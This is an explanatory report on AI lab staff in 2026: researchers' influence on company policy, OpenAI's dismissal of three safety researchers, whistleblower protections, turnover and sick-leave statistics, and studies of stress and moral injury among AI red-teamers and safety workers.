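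An OpenAI spokesperson gave another explanation, saying that the company's policy ultimately depends on how quickly its own technology is advancing. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash, and preferred to shape rules that they now thought inevitable. All of these pressures pushed the companies in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers achieved. The donation is probably the best evidence of their influence, since they had criticised that particular group.

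These were all decisions about politics. Curi does not credit the researchers with stopping a training run or delaying a model, which is what the most worried of them want. Most employees also have less leverage than these researchers. A recruiter who signed the July letter, for example, is much easier to replace than a star scientist.

Less powerful staff can increase their influence by signing open letters. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one urging limits on military AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they accused the government of trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, gave a similar reason for signing in July, saying that coordination becomes possible once people at every lab can see that the others want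 to slow down too.

The researchers' leverage may not last. In July, Alex Cloud of Anthropic described no longer writing code and instead giving instructions to Claude, which runs the experiments. If models take over more of the research, companies will have less to lose when a researcher leaves.

### OpenAI's three dismissals

OpenAI confirmed on Thursday 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three researchers. It did not name them, but the Wall Street Journal identified them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety or alignment and had signed the July letter. The dismissals took place that week, though the exact day is unclear.

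Balesni, Korbak and Wang had been outspoken. On 10 September Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy to be allowed to say so. In a reply to Coxon's thread, Wang had warned about rushing towards recursive self-improvement.

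In its first statement, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

The three answered on Thursday 8 October, with a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and separate posts on X. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) has the fullest account of the reasons they say OpenAI gave them:

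- Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that were investigating the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni had also worked on the investigation. He says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.
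- Wang says OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. According to her, she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

Balesni called the stated reasons for the dismissals a pretext. He believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests" of the company (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They also feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly.

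OpenAI replied on X that evening. The post's serial number dates it to 11:17 pm in San Francisco. It was already Friday 9 October in London, where Chan was reporting, so some accounts give that date for the announcement, eight days after OpenAI first confirmed the dismissals. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo from 7 October, in which a research leader agreed "strongly" with the three employees' recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

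Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and METR declined to comment. Wang's explanation leaves open whether she read the executive's email after she stopped needing it. Many employers would treat doing so as serious, whatever her views on safety.

Public criticism alone is probably not the reason. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July letter, and others had posted warnings as stark as Balesni's. Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI objected to what they told outsiders. If so, staff could say in public that AI might kill everyone, but giving an evaluator details was much riskier. That would matter a great deal, because an evaluator such as METR can do little with opinions.

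OpenAI had been in a similar dispute in February. The radio station KFGO, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Two such disputes in a year would make careful employees nervous even if OpenAI was right both times.

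### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act itself. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but does not have to be right.

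The law counts an incident as catastrophic only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The employee can report only to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

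METR is a private nonprofit, so it is not on the list of recipients, and neither are journalists or the public. This protection therefore probably would not cover Korbak's conversations with METR, even if everything he says about his dismissal is true. He might have a better claim if he had also reported a catastrophic danger to his managers and could show that the report contributed to his dismissal.

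An older British law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, covers Google DeepMind's London staff. It protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, but sets much stricter conditions for protecting those who go to the press. In both places, a worried researcher is safest reporting to a manager or an official, though that person may not act on the report.

### Whether to stay or leave

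Marks works at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely. This is the simplest argument for staying. If he left, the company would keep training models with one fewer person trying to make them safe, and his replacement might care less. He would also lose his say in internal debates and his early look at new models.

The argument for leaving is that safety-minded employees also help the company compete. Good alignment work makes a model easier to sell, and a respected safety team reassures customers, politicians and new recruits. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it later did. If that is right, some people lent their reputations to a company that turned out to be less cautious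 than they expected.

An employee who believes the danger is large can still justify staying if they think their lab is enough safer than its rivals to make up for speeding up the race. But people at every lab can reach the same conclusion about their own lab, and they can't all be right.

A staff member's job matters too. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, signed the July letter and wrote that a rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous for society. His work contributes directly to that acceleration, so the argument that applies to Marks is much weaker for him. He might answer that a pre-training leader who wants the ability to slow down is better than one who doesn't. That is a reasonable answer, but its value depends on whether he would use his position to slow things down.

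Joe Benton's move to METR is harder to judge. Anthropic lost an expert on supervising AI, as people who argue for staying would expect, but he took that expertise to an organization that evaluates several companies, so the field as a whole may have lost little.

The evidence on whether staff have more influence by leaving or by staying is mixed. Coxon had far more effect on politicians in the week after he resigned than he could have had by staying, but few others could expect the same attention. Staff who stayed can point to OpenAI's policy changes, but the people who talked to Mills in November still thought executives were not taking the risks seriously enough. Those who leave and those who stay can also help each other. Staff who stayed probably helped Coxon's thread spread, and their employers listen to them partly because they could leave too.

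Some staff speak freely without leaving. Hubinger and Marks were as blunt about extinction as Coxon was. But they had a tolerant employer, and the anonymous signatures on the July letter suggest that many people are less confident about speaking openly. People who leave may also be easier to believe. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he said that people often dismiss warnings from within the industry as hype (Fortune, 2024). Someone who no longer depends on the company for a salary avoids some of that suspicion.

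Confidentiality duties continue after a resignation, so people who leave are still not free to reveal what they know. To check the fears of either group, outsiders need access to models and records, as METR had after the Hugging Face attack. That depends on companies letting evaluators in and employees feeling safe answering their questions.

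## What figures on turnover and sickness absence can show

In any large workforce, some people will resign in a given month and some will be off sick with stress. The five resignation statements of autumn 2026 and the stress leave at the AI Security Institute are unusual only if ordinary turnover and illness would have produced fewer cases. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is true of the three companies, because none of them appears to publish a turnover rate. Judging roughly from official statistics, several cases of stress leave in a year would be normal at the institute.

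### How many people work at the companies

Anthropic's headcount is the easiest to estimate. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the cost at $107,000 per worker each month, or $321,000 per quarter. Dividing $1.7 billion by $321,000 gives about 5,300 workers. Because the $1.7 billion is rounded, the headcount could be anywhere from about 5,100 to 5,500.

Palazzolo's organisation chart in *Anthropic*, last updated in May 2026, gives only "around 3000 employees". The company may have grown by three-quarters within months, or the chart's figure may already have been out of date in May.

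The best available staff numbers for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of staff who signed the July letter. OpenAI's 330 signatories made up 3.3% of its staff, which implies about 10,000 people, and the same calculation gives about 10,000 for Google DeepMind. Trask took his staff numbers from LinkedIn, but his percentage for Anthropic implies about 5,400 staff, very close to the figure based on its costs, so his method probably works reasonably well. It is less reliable for Google DeepMind, because some of its staff may list their employer simply as Google.

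### How many would leave anyway

Turnover is the number of people who leave in a year divided by the average number employed. The rates in the table are assumptions, chosen to cover a wide range.

| Company | Staff | Leavers a year at 5% | At 10% | At 20% | Public safety resignations, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 | 265 | 530 | 1,060 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
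| Google DeepMind | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 |

At an annual turnover rate of 10%, about 2,500 people would leave the three companies in a year, or roughly 630 in three months. The five who publicly explained why they left would be fewer than 1% of the three-month total, or under 2% if turnover were 5%.

The true rate at Anthropic could well be near the bottom of the range. Its staff cost an average of nearly $1.3 million a year each, and people rarely quit jobs that pay so well. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, describes the sum as wages, but a company's staff costs usually include shares and taxes. New staff have a further reason to stay because, according to Coxon, none of their equity vests in the first six months. Turnover at a company that hires this fast may therefore start low and rise later, even if staff feel no differently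 about AI.

Even if Anthropic published its overall turnover rate, 15 extra resignations over safety would be hard to detect in it. At 10%, about 130 people would leave in three months, and chance alone could easily make that 110 or 155.

Figures for a single team would show unusual departures far more clearly. Kokotajlo estimated in 2024 that nearly half of OpenAI's long-term risk staff had left within several months. If such a group had 30 members and a yearly turnover of 20%, about three people would leave in six months, compared with 15 if half of them left. Even far fewer than 15 departures would have been abnormal. Kokotajlo's estimate is the clearest sign of unusual turnover on the public record, but it predates the Financial Times story by two years, and no similar estimate for 2026 appears to exist.

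### More staff, more resignations

The companies have also become much larger. In *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, Pasricha reported that Anthropic had 300 staff, up from 85 at the start of that year (probably 2023), and that OpenAI had 770, up from 375 that February. Anthropic now has almost 18 times as many staff as Pasricha reported, and OpenAI about 13 times as many.

If the same share of staff had quit over safety each year, the number quitting would have grown about as much as the companies' workforces. A longer list of resignations in 2026 than in 2023 is therefore no evidence that the average employee had become more likely to resign.

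Public cases at OpenAI have, if anything, become rarer relative to the company's size. Leike, Kokotajlo and Brundage spoke publicly about safety when they left in 2024, when the company was much smaller, and Robinson was the only comparable case in autumn 2026. This compares a whole year with about three months, and the numbers are tiny, but it doesn't support the idea that a growing share of OpenAI's staff were leaving over safety.

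### Sick leave in the civil service

The institute's staff are civil servants, so the natural comparison is with other civil servants. According to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service sickness absence, 2025* (2025), civil servants lost an average of 8.2 working days per staff year in the year to March 2025, up from 7.8 the year before. A staff year is one full-time employee's working year, so two people who each work half the week count as one.

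Mental ill-health accounted for 2.9 of the 8.2 days, or about 35%. The category includes stress and depression but also conditions such as schizophrenia, and it covers illness from any cause.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then the institute's parent department, had a lower overall figure of 5.3 days. That average includes agencies such as the Met Office and the Intellectual Property Office, so a small group of AI testers could have had little effect on it.

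The institute's own average could well be lower still, because it is in London and pays its researchers well by civil service standards. Civil servants in London lost 6.5 days, and those under 30 lost 6.9. The difference by seniority was larger, from 2.7 days in the most senior grades to 11.5 in the most junior. Senior staff may be healthier, or they may work from home when a junior colleague would report sick.

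Averages also fluctuate in a small organisation, because a few people account for most of the days lost to mental ill-health. In the Cabinet Office's figures, about four-fifths of those days fell in long-term absences, meaning absences of at least 21 working days. In an office of 150, one person's absence for half a year would add about three-quarters of a day to the average. A sharp rise at the institute might therefore be due to one or two people.

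Health & Protection's *Sickness absence far above pre-pandemic level at 150 million days* reports that workers across the economy lost 4.4 days each in 2025, and that mental health conditions were the reason for 8.9% of absences. That figure is a share of absences, while the civil service's 35% is a share of days lost, so the gap mostly reflects how long these absences last and does not show that civil servants have four times as much mental illness as other workers.

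### Stress that people attribute to work

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, estimates how many people have stress, depression or anxiety that they believe work caused or made worse. In 2025/26 there were 891,000, down from 964,000 the year before, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year*. They lost 18.2 million working days, an average of 20.4 days each. The average was 22.9 days the year before, according to HSE's *Working days lost in Great Britain*.

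The trade magazine Employee Benefits also gives a 2024/25 rate of 2,770 cases per 100,000 workers, of which 1,180 were new. If the size of the workforce hardly changed, the 2025/26 rate would be about 2,600 per 100,000, or 2.6%.

National totals change a lot from year to year. According to the Red Cross' *UK workplace mental health issues on the rise*, the number of people affected rose by 24% in one year, from 776,000 in 2023/24. It fell by 8% the following year. Part of the rise may reflect greater willingness to report a problem. If the institute's managers saw more stress among their staff over the same two years, they would need to allow for this before blaming AI.

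The institute's staff might be more prone to work stress than the average worker. Employee Benefits quotes a health and safety director who says that people aged 25 to 34 report the most work-related mental ill-health, and many of the institute's testers are probably about that age. Public administration and defence also had the highest rate of work-related illness of any sector, at 5,280 per 100,000 workers, according to a personal injury firm's analysis of the regulator's data, which Ingham cites. That rate covers bad backs as well as stress.

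### How many cases at the institute would be ordinary

Suppose an organisation has N staff, and each has the same chance p of going on stress leave in a given year. The expected number of cases is Np. The chance that nobody goes on leave is (1 − p)^N, because every one of the N people has to stay at work. The chance of exactly one case is Np(1 − p)^(N − 1). Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance of at least two:

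1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N − 1)

The institute has more than 100 technical staff plus other teams, so 100 and 150 are sensible values to try for N. No published statistic gives p directly. The 2.6% from the regulator's survey may be too high because it includes people with work-related stress who never took a day off. But it excludes stress with causes outside work, which makes it too low for comparison with the newspaper's story, since the four sources may not have known why each colleague was away. The table therefore also shows a lower and a higher value.

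| Yearly chance of stress leave (p) | Expected cases, 100 staff | Chance of at least two | Expected cases, 150 staff | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 26% | 1.5 | 44% |
| 2.6% | 2.6 | 74% | 3.9 | 90% |
| 5% | 5 | 96% | 7.5 | Over 99% |

In the middle row with 150 staff, the chance of no cases is about 2%, the chance of exactly one is about 8%, and the chance of two or more is about 90%. At an institute of that size, it would be more surprising if nobody went on stress leave all year than if several people did.

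The Financial Times wrote of "several" staff on leave or in counselling, and whether that is unusual depends on the exact number. If each of 150 staff had a 2.6% chance of such an absence in a given year, three or more cases would occur in about 75% of years and five or more in about 35%. Eight or more would occur in only about 4%, and ten or more in fewer than 1%. Three or four absences would therefore need no special explanation, but a dozen probably would.

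As a rough check against the civil service figures, if 35% of the science department's 5.3 days were due to mental ill-health, that would be about 1.9 days per person, or some 280 days a year for 150 staff. That is equivalent to 14 people taking 20 days each, or about five taking 60 days each. Using the lower absence rate of the most senior civil servants roughly halves both numbers of people. Ordinarily, then, anywhere from two or three to 14 of the 150 staff could be off each year with mental ill-health of any kind.

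Five people going on leave within three months, such as between a major launch and the end of the summer, would be much stronger evidence of a problem than five spread over a year. With 150 staff, the expected number in three months would be about one, and five or more would happen by chance only about once in 300 such periods.

These odds assume that one person's absence has no effect on anyone else's. That is unrealistic in a small team, because the remaining staff have to take on the absent person's work, and a bad manager or an impossible deadline affects everyone at once. Clusters are therefore more common than the formula suggests, even in ordinary offices, and the true chance is higher than one in 300. A cluster would point to a shared cause but would not show what that cause was.

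Fear of AI could have contributed to stress leave at the institute even if the number of cases was normal. The national rate includes people made ill by problems such as bullying and shift work, so the institute could have a similar rate for a less common reason.

### The cases nobody hears about

Newspapers and social media focus on dramatic cases. Coxon's first post had 169 million views, while the hundreds of people who presumably left the same companies that autumn for a better salary or a shorter commute drew almost no attention. When a new resignation makes news, reporters also list others from the past several years, which can make resignations seem more frequent than they are.

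The same happens with illness. Among 1,000 offices of 150 people, where each person has a 2.6% chance of taking stress leave in a year, about six offices would have ten or more cases by chance alone. A reporter who heard about one of those six could write an accurate and alarming story. The Financial Times was presumably interested in the institute because of its work, so this matters less here than it would for an office noticed only because its staff were ill.

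Staff also hide safety fears because they have confidentiality duties, hold unvested shares or want to work in the industry again. Some tell their manager the real reason but tell everyone else that they want a change.

The share of departures due to safety fears depends on how many people left over them without saying so publicly. About 630 people left in three months, so the five public cases set a minimum of just under 1%. If nine others left over safety for each person who said so, the total would be 50, or about 8% of departures. If 49 others did, the total would be 250, or about 40%, and safety would be one of the main reasons people leave. Nothing in the public record rules out a total of 50. A total of 250 would be hard to keep quiet, because 245 people would have to hide their reasons from reporters looking for such stories.

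Sickness records miss people as well. An employee can self-certify a short absence and give migraine as the reason. Some people keep working when they are ill, especially before a launch, and somebody who resigns before asking for leave never appears in the absence figures. Counselling is normally confidential, so colleagues may not know about it. The newspaper's four sources could easily have undercounted, though the cases they knew about were probably the more serious ones.

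### Who has the missing figures

The companies' personnel departments know who left, when, from which team and after how long. The most useful comparison would be between safety teams and other research teams at the same company, quarter by quarter since 2024. Both groups have similar pay and similar offers from rivals, so a higher departure rate among safety staff would suggest that something about their work or treatment was driving them out. It could also mean that organisations such as METR were hiring. Notes from exit interviews would help separate these explanations, though people are often tactful in them. An anonymous survey of former staff could get franker answers, if the companies waived confidentiality for it.

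The Cabinet Office should already hold much of this information for the institute. Departments send it returns on sickness absence every quarter, and it has been responsible for the institute since July 2026. It could publish how many days the institute's staff lost to mental ill-health in each year since 2024, and how many people were involved. An MP could ask for this in a written question. If the numbers were small enough to identify someone, officials could give a range or combine two years.

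The regular statistics are unlikely to answer the question. They give one average for each department and its agencies together, so they do not separate out the institute, and the edition covering the year to March 2026 would end before the summer in question. The break-up of the science department will also make later years hard to compare with earlier ones. Employers often buy counselling from an outside provider, which could tell the institute how many staff used the service each year without naming them.

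## Research and first-person accounts of strain in AI work

Research on similar work can show which explanations for illness among staff at the AI Security Institute are plausible. Even a full count of absences there would not show what made people ill. There is fairly good evidence that provoking a chatbot into producing abusive material upsets people for a while, and weaker evidence that the distress lasts. The evidence on people who fear an AI catastrophe comes mostly from people who volunteered to answer a survey. No published study appears to have measured the health of staff at the institute or at a frontier lab.

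### Demands and control

In 1979 Robert Karasek proposed the demand-control model, which is still one of the best-known theories of stress at work. Demands are the pace, amount and difficulty of the work. Control is how much say people have over how they do it, and how much they can use their skills. The model predicts the most harm when demands are high and control is low.

| | Low control | High control |
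|---|---|---|
| High demands | High-strain job: the most harm | Active job: tiring, but people learn and stay motivated |
| Low demands | Passive job: skills and interest fade | Low-strain job: little harm |

Researchers disagree about whether control over their work protects people from the effects of heavy demands, or whether a lack of it is an additional burden. Later theories also include other forms of help, such as supportive colleagues and training. *From Gains to Strains* (2025), a study of burnout among software developers, uses one of these theories, the job demands-resources model. It treats the pressure and extra work of adopting AI as demands, and autonomy and chances to learn as resources.

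A model tester faces high demands before a launch, but their control is harder to judge. Testers usually decide how to attack an AI model, which takes skill and imagination, while the company sets the launch date and decides whether to release the model. Karasek's idea of control covers people's own work, not what others do with the results. So a tester with enough time has an active job, which becomes a high-strain job as the deadline approaches. This fits the reports of strain around launches at the institute. Because of how Karasek defines control, his theory is of little help in understanding testers' lack of power over releases, however frustrating that may be.

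Some testers may also have less control over their work. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming (deliberately attacking an AI system to find its faults) or worked closely with it. More than half had under a year's experience. Ren and colleagues found that resistance and inertia inside organisations made the testing less effective. They did not study the testers' health, but a junior tester whose employer resists the work has a job closer to Karasek's high-strain type than a senior researcher at the institute does.

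A capability researcher may work just as hard as a tester on a deadline, but probably chooses more of their own experiments and could quickly find another job. The model would therefore predict less strain for the researcher.

### How moral injury might arise

Moral injury could explain distress that workload can't. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing AI can cause moral injury, though it draws on other people's research and has no sample of its own. In the account it uses, people with moral injury take what they did, saw or failed to stop as a sign of what they are really like, and feel guilt and shame.

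Red-teaming could cause this because the tester takes part in creating the harmful content. A content moderator looks at a racist post that someone else wrote, whereas a tester may have to think like a white supremacist to get a model to write one. Pendse and colleagues point to studies of American veterans in which those who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, even after the researchers accounted for their exposure to violence.

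Typing a nasty prompt is very different from killing somebody, and testers know they are talking to a machine. Pendse and colleagues answer this objection with a virtual reality experiment in which participants had to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. This makes it plausible that an hour with a chatbot can upset a tester, but the distress would have to last much longer to count as moral injury.

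A tester at the institute could suffer moral injury from playing the villain, or from finding a danger and failing to stop the release. A capability researcher could suffer it from building the model, but only if they believe the work is wrong, and many think it will do great good.

The harm researchers fear also hasn't happened yet. A soldier's moral injury comes from a past event, whereas a researcher's fear of extinction is about the future, which makes it closer to ordinary dread. A researcher would have more reason to feel guilty after a particular decision, such as helping with a release they thought was unsafe.

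### Studies of people who test AI

Much of what is known about testers' mental health comes from Zhang, Amores and colleagues' 2024 paper, *AURA*. In the summer of 2023, they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming.

Participants described guilt, intrusive thoughts and being constantly on guard outside work. One could no longer watch programmes involving crimes against children. Zhang and colleagues also found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. One tester liked working from a ready-made list of prompts because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this." The model's answers would presumably have been just as unpleasant, so the tester's relief suggests that some of the distress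 comes from taking part, as the theory of moral injury predicts.

The survey results are milder than the interview accounts. On average, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good (3.46 out of 5), and nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare (2.56 out of 7). People who spent more hours a week with the material slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who worked for longer stretches (0.43). The length of the stretches accounts for about 18% of the variation in sleep ratings. Red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on the material, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40.

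Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group. They recruited many of their participants through technology companies and their contractors, so they could easily have missed people who had already left because of the work.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured people before and after testing, which gives better evidence about cause. Their 20 volunteers were students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many Koreans consider inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul. Each spent about 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce insults about people like them.

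The volunteers' distress, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose sharply. The average rise was 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a large effect by the usual standards (calculated by dividing the test statistic, 4.81, by the square root of the number of people, 20). Negative feelings rose by almost as much relative to their spread. The volunteers also became less confident about how others saw their group, but their own self-esteem did not change significantly.

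Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 of the 20 thought the session was too short, and the work also gave participants a sense of agency.

The rise in distress was immediate, but the study can't show how long it lasted. The study may also overstate the effect on professionals, because the researchers chose people who had already been hurt by the stereotype. A biologist who gets a model to produce a recipe for anthrax, for example, isn't reading insults about themselves. But the researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an employer that doesn't screen its testers might see worse reactions.

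Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) add that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming task or raise concerns in public, but their paper, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, is an essay, not a study. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research worked on this paper, Zhang's and Pendse's, so the three are not independent. Pendse and colleagues rely mainly on Zhang's study and a newspaper article for their list of testers' symptoms. Much of the argument about professional testers therefore rests on fewer than 20 people.

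Anthropic had more encouraging results from temporary workers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes how the company gave them clear warnings, recommended well-being exercises and surveyed those who reviewed the resulting conversations. According to Pendse and colleagues, these workers felt positive about their tasks. But models were much weaker in 2022, and a temporary worker who disliked the job could stop.

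### Staff who argue for safety

Responsible-AI staff try to make AI products fair and safe, often while a colleague is trying to meet a deadline. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) reports interviews with 26 of them. Eleven did this work in their own time, outside their official jobs, and a few described problems with stress.

Several practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described what the study calls ethical fatigue, the strain of arguing for fairness where managers reward speed. "You care about ethics, but it always takes a back seat to delivery," one said. Jan Leike had used almost the same image when he left OpenAI, although he was worried about far more powerful systems. Losing such arguments at work can evidently exhaust people even if they don't fear for humanity's survival.

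The best figures on people who do fear for it come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, a writer on psychology, described on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on such risks. His team asked people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes about the psychological challenges of their work. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. The most common problems were:

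- difficulty switching off from work (68%)
- imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for the job (60%)
- some experience of burnout (59%)
- guilt (56%)
- anxiety or worry about the work (54%)

The median respondent chose six problems from the list. Just over half said these problems at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. If the institute's staff are similar, strain would be common there, but long sick leave would be much rarer.

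The percentages are probably too high for the field as a whole, because people who are struggling have more reason to answer a survey about psychological challenges. Greenberg also said that people use "burnout" to mean different things, such as losing motivation or feeling too stressed to function, so not all of the 59% would meet the WHO's definition.

Fear of catastrophe may not be the main cause either. In *Nature*'s international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The questions differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Still, young researchers in many fields work long hours, compete for status and worry about their next job, and about half think about leaving without believing that their field could cause a catastrophe.

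Fear could still make ordinary pressures worse. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, had talked to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They described clients who lived in a constant low-level state of emergency, checked the news compulsively and felt unable to stop working.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports this with an eyewitness account. The writer spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a workplace shared by staff of many AI safety organisations, and saw a fair amount of burnout. One newcomer burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone didn't seem to explain it. The newcomer already had trouble separating work from private life, and people there talked about AI over lunch, at home and at evening events.

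A senior programme manager told the writer that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop. The writer also blames poor management and unclear expectations for some of the unhappiness, and acknowledges that other intense fields may have the same problems.

### Comparable jobs

Content moderators are the usual comparison for AI testers, and they are harmed mainly by what they have to look at. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress. They write "only 93.1%", but the "only" may be a slip. Moderators with more exposure tended to have more distress, much as people who worked longer hours tended to sleep worse in Zhang's survey.

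This comparison suits testers who deal with sexual abuse, violence or hate speech better than it suits most of the institute's work. A list of laboratory equipment for making a pathogen is frightening because of what someone could do with it, but reading it is not like watching a video of a murder.

Cyber testers are closer to other security staff, who are also under considerable strain. *Cyber Exodus* (2026) cites a study in which 44% of 50 practitioners reported severe stress and burnout from work. They mostly blamed the nature of the work, unsupportive workplaces and unrealistic expectations. It also cites a study that found the unpredictable timing of incidents was a leading source of stress for incident responders. Launch dates are usually less sudden than break-ins, but the institute's own incident in August 2026 would have required some of its staff to respond without warning.

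Climate scientists and nuclear-weapons scientists are better comparisons for people who worry about the future. A climate scientist measures a danger, reports it and then depends on governments and companies to act. A tester or alignment researcher who studies whether people could lose control of AI is in much the same position.

Nuclear-weapons scientists helped to create the danger, as capability researchers may be doing. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany was no longer building a bomb, but most of his colleagues stayed. Huxiu compares today's researchers with Robert Oppenheimer, who recalled in a documentary twenty years later what he had thought at the first nuclear test. By then, he knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Capability researchers have less certain grounds for guilt, because nobody has yet seen what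 a superintelligence would do.

| Job | Closest comparison | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tester of abusive or violent output | Content moderator | The tester helps to create the material |
| Cyber tester | Security staff | The tester mostly attacks simulated networks |
| Tester or alignment researcher who studies loss of control | Climate scientist | Climate scientists have a much longer record of measurements and can usually publish them |
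| Capability researcher | Nuclear-weapons scientist | AI has far more peaceful uses, and the harm is still a forecast |

### What AI staff have described

The most dramatic account of illness is about being replaced by AI, not about catastrophe. In *AI anxiety is so widespread*, Barry (2026) retells the story of Chris Brockett, a Microsoft researcher who found a program that could do essentially everything he had spent decades learning. He panicked so badly that he mistook it for a heart attack and ended up in hospital. He later said he had seen "a future where I wasn't involved".

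Fortune republished Barry's article in January 2026 under a headline about veteran Microsoft researchers having panic attacks. The article describes only one such researcher, Brockett, who was afraid of becoming useless, not of AI killing anyone. His story comes from a book that Barry dates to 2022, so it can't be evidence of a wave of panic in 2026.

Barry also quotes Dario Amodei, who said that being good at writing code was "like a part of my identity" and that he found something threatening in systems that could do it better. This is a mild version of the same fear, and nothing suggests that it made him unwell.

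That fear is common outside the AI companies too. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review of research, cites a report that 41% of American workers worried about AI making their jobs obsolete, and a study that linked emotional exhaustion to people's belief that AI could replace them. Lenny's Newsletter (2026) surveyed technology workers and found that burnout had risen 11 percentage points in a year, and that about half felt shaken by AI and less sure of their value. If burnout rose at the frontier labs over the same period, part of the rise may have had the same causes as elsewhere in the industry.

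Jacob Coxon's account is the clearest example of fear of catastrophe. He told New York Magazine, as Huxiu retells it, that his job at first felt much like other mathematical research, and that he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. By the time he left, he thought he might be really afraid of the models Anthropic was about to train, or of the ones after them. He feared that humans would start to lose control of the research itself. He also told the BBC that staff still at the companies were "genuinely frightened", according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). His remark about them is second-hand evidence, but Samuel Marks and others who stayed had written similar things themselves.

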